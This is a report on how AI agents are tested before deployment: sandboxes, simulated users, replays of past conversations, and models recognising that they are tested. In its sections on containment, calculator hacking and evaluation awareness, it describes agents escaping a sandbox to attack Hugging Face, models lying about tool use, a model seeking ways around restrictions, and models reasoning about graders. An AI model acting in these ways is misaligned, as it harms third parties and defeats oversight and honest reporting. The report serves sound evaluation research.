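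A developer could repeat this with many past faults to estimate a catch rate. If a stage caught 24 of 30, its measured rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 61% to 92%. The faults would have to include some that engineers hadn't used to improve the stage. Otherwise the rate would mostly measure how well the stage catches faults it already has tests for.

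## How is a sandbox for an AI agent built to resemble real work?

An AI agent that can issue refunds or delete files could do lasting damage in a canary release, so developers first run it in a sandbox. The agent is the one they intend to deploy, but everything around it is copied, replaced with a stand-in or left out.

### The parts of a sandbox

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has most of the parts in a simple form. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return part of an order. The agent talks to this customer, uses software tools to read and change a shop's or an airline's database, and has to follow the company's policies. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, explain that the agent succeeds if the final database exactly matches the correct one and its replies contain the required information. Sandboxes for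 coding or office work add a whole isolated computer.

| Part | What it reproduces | What it usually leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated machine | The operating system, programs and commands | Slow networks and other people's work on the same systems |
| Resettable files and databases | The structure of the data and the immediate effect of a change | Mistakes that build up over weeks, and colleagues' edits |
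| Mock services | The format and likely content of each reply | Delays, outages and side effects, such as a card in the post |
| Read-only live services | Current content and real delays | The effects of any change the agent would make |
| Simulated users | Requests, answers and follow-up questions | Real impatience and confusion, and harm to a person |
| Permissions | What the agent may do and when it must ask | Whether a busy manager reads a request before approving it |
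| Scoring | Whether the agent finished the task, and how | What the people affected would have thought of the work |

Resetting the data after each trial gives every agent the same starting point. *REAL*, a benchmark for agents that use websites, has 112 tasks on copies of 11 popular sites, and the copies respond the same way every time. But a reset also erases the consequences of mistakes. If an agent creates a duplicate customer record each time it does a task, the duplicates will cause confusion within weeks of deployment, but the agent will never encounter them in a sandbox that resets. To find this fault, the developer has to run a long series of tasks without resetting.

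Mock services that always answer at once also hide faults caused by late replies. For example, an agent might order a replacement card, then order another because the bank's server completed the first order but replied too late. Developers can make the mock delay or drop some replies, but they need logs from the real service to know how often to do so.

Permissions should match those in deployment. An agent with administrator rights in the sandbox never has to wait for approval, and one with too few rights can't make some of the mistakes it would make in deployment.

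A score based only on the final state can miss harmful steps. Two agents may leave identical databases even though one read another customer's address. Developers can detect this by logging and scoring every tool call, but they shouldn't require one fixed sequence of steps, because many tasks have several acceptable solutions.

### Nubank's simulated customers

In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) provide rare evidence of how sandbox results compare with deployment. They tested customer-support agents at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, using the commercial simulator Snowglobe. Snowglobe plans a range of requests and communication styles, then creates simulated customers who respond to the agent's messages.

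When the agent calls a tool, for example to look up a delivery address, Snowglobe intercepts the call and invents a result. There is no simulated bank behind the tools. The model that plays the customer also writes the tool results, based on a partial record of that customer's situation and rules about how the tools relate. If the agent looks up an address twice, it should get the same answer unless it has changed the address in between. (OpenAI uses a tool simulator for a related purpose, when it replays past work.)

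The agent can choose its own tools and use them in any order without touching real accounts. But the method tests nothing beyond the tool call, so it omits delays, lasting records, side effects and faults in the bank's systems. Services the agent only reads from, such as a library of help articles, can stay live.

The researchers checked the simulator against four versions of a card-delivery agent that Nubank had already deployed. They set up the simulator with 4,000 real conversations and kept another 4,000 (1,000 per version) for the comparison. They generated 250 simulated conversations per version. A language model judged every conversation on five pass/fail criteria, such as whether the agent had mishandled a request for a new card. The researchers also built a simpler simulator by prompting one model to play the customer and another to invent the tool results. The table gives the average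 failure rate over the five criteria.

| Version | Production | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe's rates correlated with the production rates at 0.74. It ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. Those two were 0.7 points apart in simulation, within the margin of error, so Snowglobe effectively failed to distinguish two versions that differed by 4.5 points in production.

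The simpler simulator ranked the best version last, and its correlation was −0.09. Yet both simulators' failure rates were off by about 5.7 points on average. Most of the simpler one's error came from a single version, which was enough to ruin the ranking. A developer who checked only the average error would have thought the two simulators equally good.

Four versions are too few to establish that Snowglobe ranks agents reliably. A random ranking of four would put both the best and the worst in the right place one time in 12, and a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.77 to 0.99. When the researchers resampled the simulated conversations, version 4 ranked best in 97% of the resamples and version 2 ranked worst in all of them. This shows that 250 conversations were enough to identify the best and worst of these versions, but not that Snowglobe would place a fifth version correctly.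 The result does support Nubank's practice of using the simulator to look for large differences and leaving small ones to live tests.

The simulated customers also wrote far too much, typically 111 words in six messages, compared with 19 words in three for real customers. A quarter of the simulated conversations reached the limit of eight customer messages. The extra length may make the test easier in one respect, because a customer who writes more has probably given the agent more of the details it needs. Seven experts read 50 real conversations and 50 simulated ones from the latest version, without the tool calls, and correctly identified 77 of the 100 as real or simulated.

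### What the live tests add

Nubank then used Snowglobe to develop a successor that handles a wider range of card requests. The fifth of five versions transferred customers to human staff unnecessarily in 16.0% of simulated conversations, compared with 22.4% for the first. In a live A/B test, the new agent raised the self-service rate (the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person) by 4.90 percentage points. It also raised a customer satisfaction score, which runs from −100 to 100, by 36.69 points.

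These gains are large, but they don't directly test the simulator's prediction. The simulation compared the fifth version with the first, while the live test compared the new agent with the old card-delivery agent. Some of the improvement may have come from the wider range of requests.

Next, the researchers tested 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations to find a replacement for the underlying model. They chose Qwen3.5, a model whose weights anyone can download. In simulation, it failed to complete 22.6% of conversations, compared with 37.6% for the existing model. But it failed 35.2% of checks on whether it had retrieved the right status information, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. The team reduced these failures by revising the prompt, then ran another live test. Self-service rose by 8.82 points and satisfaction didn't change significantly. The simulator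 was useful here mainly because it exposed a weakness that engineers could fix before any customer encountered it.

Neither live test shows how many good candidates the simulator rejected. To estimate that, Nubank would have to try a few rejected candidates on a small share of customers.

Alcobaça and colleagues also report that development time fell from 21.2 days per version to 4.4. The two figures come from different agents at different times, so simulation may not account for the whole difference. Two of the 16 authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, and the others work for Nubank. The live gains came from real customers, but the simulator's ability to rank versions still needs an independent test with more versions.

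### Do simulated users behave like people?

Nubank's real and simulated customers had different problems to solve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by having 451 people and 31 simulated users work through the same 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. Simulated users tended to volunteer all the details at once and rarely complained when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and wrote short messages 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people.

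The choice of model to simulate the user also affects the score. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who upgrades the simulated user between two tests could easily mistake the resulting change in score for an improvement in the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues then had people attempt 18 of the tasks with the agent. With US participants, the agent succeeded in 31% of the tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and in only 39% of those it had completed in three of the five. Part of this difference between simulated and human results is a selection effect. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so the "impossible" group will include tasks that the agent can complete but failed by chance.

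The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The average gap between its success rates with simulated and human users was larger for the first group, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7.

Simulators imitate users better when they are given descriptions of real people. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with language models on mathematics problems or documents, then rated them. Detailed user profiles raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. However, the researchers built each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then had to imitate. A developer predicting how future users will behave doesn't have that information.

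*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) partly avoided this problem by removing examples from the conversation under test, although some style instructions still came from it. A language model judged whether simulated and real users matched on five traits. Giving the simulated users profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge already matched 93% of the time without a profile, so the improvement came from the other four traits, such as writing style and pacing, whose average match rate rose from about 7% to 33%.

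When Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench's simulated customers these profiles, the agent's average success fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. In one case, a terse customer asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four instead of two. A real customer might well cause the same mistake. In another case, the simulator failed rather than the agent, because the customer was supposed to keep insisting on a refund but agreed to a cancellation at once. No people attempted these tasks in the experiment, so it's unclear whether the lower success rates are more accurate.

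Telling a model to act out an emotion can make its behavior less realistic. One model, told that it was "extremely distraught", wrote stage directions for its own sobbing. Removing such instructions from the retail tasks raised the agent's success by up to 16.7 points.

Models trained specifically to imitate users are now much more convincing than general-purpose models. In *TRACER* (2026), people who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side picked the real one more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, when the trained simulator did. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that another trained simulator scored 94.0 on Zhu and colleagues' fidelity test, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5.

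A simulated user can sound like a real one without behaving like one. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), showing simulators real messages to imitate made their wording more lifelike for 11 of 12 models but didn't consistently make their feedback more realistic. Meshi, Balog and colleagues suggest a better test in *ConvApparel*. They recorded people talking to a good shopping assistant and a deliberately bad one. Developers can use the recordings to check whether a simulated user becomes dissatisfied when a real one would, which it must do to help them choose between the two assistants.

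Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for a broad comparison of agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain with human users. If the agents rank differently with humans, the developer shouldn't rely on the simulated ranking.

### Work that passes the tests but isn't good enough

Automated scoring can be wrong even when the users are real. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people disagreed with 70.6% of the failures τ-bench recorded, judging them successes, and with 33% of the successes, judging them failures or only partial successes. Neither the people's judgments nor the program's can be treated as the correct answer, because a customer may not know that the agent refunded the wrong item, and the database doesn't record that the customer had to ask five times.

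In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR studied the same problem in coding. SWE-bench Verified gives agents 500 real problems from open-source projects and scores their solutions with automated tests. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions for METR without knowing whether a person or a model had written the code.

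They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, approval rates were about 24 percentage points below the automated scores, and roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would have been rejected. Some solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

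This doesn't mean that half of the agents' work was useless. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviewer's comments, whereas a human developer normally would. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models. The tests may also mislead a developer choosing between models, because GPT-5's code was noticeably lower in quality than the Anthropic models' code.

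Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR found little of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found valid ones for only one problem. A developer can check for both errors by having experts review a random sample of passes and failures.

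### Realism and containment

The most realistic sandbox would give the agent live accounts and an open internet connection, but then its mistakes would affect people who had nothing to do with the test. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR's independent review found that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, trying to work out how to get past a hacking evaluation.

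Besides harming Hugging Face, an escape like this undermines the evaluation. If agents can get help or information from outside the sandbox, their scores no longer measure how well they perform the task the evaluators set.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the controls the company introduced after pausing research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Code written by a model now runs in stronger isolation, and fewer accounts have permanent access rights. The company designed its networks so that breaking through one barrier isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal systems. Automated monitors check the agents' actions and reasoning, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of monitored runs. OpenAI says these changes have caused great cost and delay to its research.

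In October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, makes sandboxed environments the main form of containment during research.

An agent without internet access needs local copies of the documentation, software packages and websites that it would use at work. These copies go out of date and leave out changing page layouts, outages and hostile content planted by strangers. If they are too artificial, a model may recognise the sandbox and behave differently. Read-only access to live sites is more realistic, but an agent can reveal private information in the requests it sends. Developers who allow it should limit which sites the agent can reach and keep private data out of the sandbox.

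A developer can spread the realism over more than one stage. It can look for dangerous behaviour in a closed sandbox, then measure the effects of real delays and real people in a supervised trial where, for example, the agent drafts refunds and an employee approves them. For a model with strong hacking skills, containment should take priority over realism whenever they conflict. An unrealistic sandbox may lead the developer to choose the wrong model, but an escape harms people who never agreed to take part in the test.

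## Can replaying past conversations forecast how a new model will behave?

A developer whose chatbot is already in use can test a new model on what real people asked instead of inventing users. OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, uses the new model to regenerate only the next reply in a recorded conversation. The developer can't simply rerun the whole conversation, because the user's second message was a response to the old model's first reply. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists the method alongside fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial audits.

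In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), half of the forecasts came within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate of misbehaviour. For the newest model in the study, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change.

### Making a forecast

Williams and colleagues follow five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
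2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers write instructions for a grading model for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and freeze them. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

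Because the messages are a random sample of real use, the rates need no reweighting. GPT-5.2 judged replayed conversations to be tests about as rarely as it did real ones. The comparison in the last step checks the forecast but not the grader. If the grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate even though the true rate is twice as high.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing tool results or claiming to be working in the background. Only the GPT-5.4 forecast was made before the researchers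 had seen the results, since the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Which way the rates will move

Before a release, a developer wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts that the company had selected because they made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine categories of misbehaviour over three changes of model. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

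Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties in the extremist content category. None of the prompts drew such content from any of the models, so they could not predict whether it would become more or less common. Excluding that category, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. Where the real change was smaller than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the hard prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

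Like many robot simulators, the simulation can get a comparison right even when its absolute numbers are wrong. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, harassment fell from 34.2 to 29.2 cases per 100,000 replies in simulation and from 70.4 to 56.0 in deployment. The simulated rate was about half the real rate for both models, so the simulation still showed the decline.

### How common each misbehaviour will be

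Over 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, where a rise from 5 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 100 to 200. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others whichever model is in use, and any forecast that gets the rough magnitudes right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The median errors are also nearly equal, at 1.47-fold and 1.53-fold.

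The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
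| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For the formal test, the researchers scored each forecast rate f by how improbable it made the real count of K cases in N replies:

−[K log f + (N − K) log(1 − f)] / N

The simulation's forecasts were better than assuming unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (lower is better; p = 0.66). The score gives the most weight to common misbehaviour. Made-up facts are about nine times as common as calculator hacking, so the 2.5-fold error on made-up facts worsened the average score more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

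The simulation did better where rates changed substantially. In eight of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, its forecast was closer than a forecast of no change. But before deployment, a developer can only see which categories are forecast to change. In eight categories, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5-fold. The real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of these and in the opposite direction in three.

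The timing also weakens the result. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and these did not significantly beat either the hard prompts or the unchanged rates. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before the team had seen the outcomes. The new forecasts clearly beat the hard prompts. Later, the team found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. For example, it had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the unchanged rate look much less accurate as a forecast than it was. After the corrections, the advantage over the hard prompts was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers say it shouldn't count as confirmed.

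### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. An earlier OpenAI post, quoted by the forum user Jayjader, traces this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and made up most of that model's deceptive behaviour after release.

When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's deployment using conversations with GPT-5, the audit found calculator hacking. OpenAI could have discovered it this way before the release, even though GPT-5 had not behaved that way. This is an advantage over a fixed set of tests, where someone must think of the misbehaviour before writing a test for it.

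Calculator hacking is only one discovery, though, and a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations after release found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about 3 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and almost certainly at least ten times. But the conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour with ten or more cases, and calculator hacking is the main evidence that it can find one at all.

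The simulation was also much better at discovering this behaviour than at forecasting its rate, which it put 21 times too low for GPT-5.4.

### Changed conversations or an inexact replay?

A forecast can be wrong because users talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay doesn't work exactly like the live product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to messages from its own real conversations. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and R the real rate. Then

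F/R = (F/S) × (S/R)

F and S come from the same model in the same replay environment, so F/S measures the effect of using old conversations. S and R come from the same model and the same conversations, so S/R measures the effect of the environment. These effects can cancel out, so if using old conversations doubles the rate and the replay environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

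The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this. Calculator hacking also depends on a browser, so slight differences in how the browser works during replay could easily change how often the hacking occurs.

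This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay environment but can't control how users' questions change from month to month. They can also check for this kind of error before a release by simulating the current model on its own past conversations and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 and its real rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But this correction isn't reliable. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, the same method would have lowered a good forecast of 12.0 to 8.0, when the real rate was 11.4. Across the nine content categories with these figures, it would have reduced the typical error only from about 1.48-fold to 1.39-fold.

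### Replaying an agent's work

Hand-built tests of agents can give misleading results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. But replaying an agent's real work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, the files and servers it used will have changed since, and an unreleased model can't safely act on the live systems.

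Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model answer the agent's tool calls. They gave this tool simulator four aids:

- The record of the original run. If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same result, including failures such as a lost connection. These matter because unexpected failures often lead agents to misbehave.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run commands there if they don't need a network.
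- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services, to find out what a request would probably have returned.

The test of the simulator used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge, also a language model, saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task in random order and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, where guessing would give 50%.

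A simulation can pass this test and still give a badly wrong forecast. Suppose that real servers refuse the agent access in 2% of tasks and simulated ones in 0.2%, and that the agent misbehaves only after a refusal. The forecast rate of misbehavior would then be a tenth of the real rate. Yet even a judge who knew both percentages would mistake the simulated version for the real one 49.1% of the time, because in most pairs neither version contains a refusal. The judge used in the test, which was based on GPT-5.4 like the tool simulator, may also have missed clues that a better judge would notice.

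Comparing the rates of misbehaviour in replays with the real rates is a more direct test. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own work with GPT-5.4, the rates were roughly within the margins of error of the real ones. This is the easiest case, because the same model will often repeat its earlier calls, and the simulator can then copy the recorded results. A new model takes different paths, so the original record is less useful. The researchers forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues don't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later record, so they haven't yet shown that the method can forecast a new agent's behaviour.

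### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private ones. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

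Replaying old, simple conversations forecasts a new model's behavior better than one might expect. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Even so, calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies at about its real rate. But the forecasts can still be very wrong, as 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor could therefore use WildChat to look for common faults, but not to certify a particular rate.

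Forecasts from WildChat are least accurate for agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in six such categories than in the rest. They also report an average error of only 3.6-fold over all the misalignment categories, so the two figures must come from different calculations. A large gap is still plausible because WildChat contains little agent work. Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

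Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that Anthropic researchers had also assessed with Petri, a tool that invents risky scenarios, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Nobody compared either ranking with the other companies' real conversations, so this shows only that two proxies agree. Petri is meant to uncover rare and serious misbehaviour, while WildChat mostly contains ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect common faults, such as made-up facts.

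### Replaying requests to test servers

Engineers who run language models also replay recorded requests, but to test how much work their servers can handle. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, recorded agents working on programming and security tasks, then replayed the requests. To keep the load the same each time, they reused the recorded tool results and, where possible, forced the model to call the same tool as before. In 95% of sessions, the replay sent the model at most 1.18 times as much text as the original. When the agents did the tasks afresh, the corresponding figure was as high as 4.98.

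Forcing the agent's choices makes a load test repeatable, but it would make a forecast of behaviour useless, because the developer wants to observe those choices. A successful load test is therefore no evidence that the model's answers are good or its actions are safe.

Both kinds of replay depend on having the right recordings. Gretz and colleagues first adjusted their servers using public recordings made with other models. When they replayed sessions recorded with the models they were going to deploy, the servers could handle only about half as many sessions at once, with about 60% of the throughput. A company that had bought its hardware based on the public recordings would have needed about two-thirds more. The new recordings also exposed a fault in how the system divided work between servers. The fault had not appeared with the public recordings because it occurs only when many sessions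 begin with the same long instructions, as real agents' sessions do.

### What past conversations leave out

OpenAI's recordings were closer to deployment than any public set, but Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, Temporary Chats, requests from other companies' software, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about how a model would behave for, say, a law firm that uploads contracts through a business account. The researchers excluded this data partly for privacy and partly because their software couldn't process attachments. They also had identifying details removed automatically and published only totals.

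The method also simulates only one reply, so it can't show how users react to the new model or how a conversation develops over many turns. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but it might still matter for behaviour that builds up slowly. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional dependence in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies, three times the forecast of 10.6, although the study doesn't show whether the missing turns caused the gap.

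The way people use a model also changes over time. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI changing the models' instructions, but it suggests that developers should replay their most recent conversations. Developers need other tests for rare failures, since OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

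The effects of new abilities are harder to forecast from past conversations, because people don't ask an old model to do things it can't do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. When it met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behavior. The company noticed it only after a limited group of its own staff began using the model under monitoring, and then paused their access.

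## What if the system can tell that it is being tested?

In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI agent found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, queued for automatic dispensing with no pharmacist on duty. The agent, Claude Mythos 5, wrote in its reasoning that this was "a classic agentic safety test" and tried to work out the correct behaviour. It concluded that it should raise the alarm but not intervene. Anthropic describes the case in the model's system card, the safety report it publishes with each major release.

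The result is misleading only if the agent would have handled a real prescription differently. "Evaluation awareness" can mean that a model labels a transcript as a test when asked, that it reasons about being tested without being asked, or that it behaves differently when it recognises a test, but only the last of these directly biases a result.

The size of the bias is easy to write down. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test cases. It misbehaves at a rate m₁ in those cases and m₀ in the rest, which are otherwise alike. The test then measures

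a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀

This differs from m₀, the rate in a deployment where the model never suspects a test, by a(m₀ − m₁). If a is 80%, m₀ is 10% and m₁ is 4%, the test shows 5.2%, about half the deployment rate. If m₁ is also 10%, the test shows 10% however often the model recognises it. If m₁ is 15%, perhaps because the model treats the harm as unreal, the test shows 14% and makes the model look worse than it is.

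### How often models recognise a test

In an early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen test is rated more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

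OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 are more lopsided. Williams and colleagues gave finished transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each transcript was a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about graders or oversight outside the scenario.

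| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoned unprompted that it was in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

When the researchers replayed real conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This is good evidence that real prompts remove most of the signs of a test. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations. A new model would continue conversations written partly by its predecessor, which might look less natural to it.

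The near-perfect detection of traditional tests is also less alarming because many of them are obvious. The copies relied largely on cues such as exam-style questions, and the real conversations they mistook for tests were often schoolwork or users trying out the model. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it is being tested is itself a hint. A model that answers correctly when asked may never have considered the possibility while it was working.

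Reading a model's reasoning has the opposite weakness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness was falling.

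Training can cause a similar confusion. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) followed the o3 model through a phase of training that was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment training. During that phase, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Between the end of the phase and o3's release, metagaming in a test about falsifying records fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

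Developers therefore also look at the model's internal activity. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used probes, which check for patterns associated with testing, and a natural language autoencoder, which translates internal activity into text. Anthropic also asked the model afterwards how likely it was that it had been tested. All three measures distinguished audits from real use, but they correlated only weakly with one another. Audits built from real coding sessions scored about as natural as real sessions on the probes, but much less natural on the other two measures.

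The choice of measure can change which test seems more realistic. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that probes could not distinguish real sessions from scenarios based on them, whereas the model's own ratings could not distinguish real sessions from invented scenarios run in a real coding environment. Anthropic attributes the disagreement to its two sets of real transcripts, which the two measures ranked in opposite order.

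### Whether recognition changes behaviour

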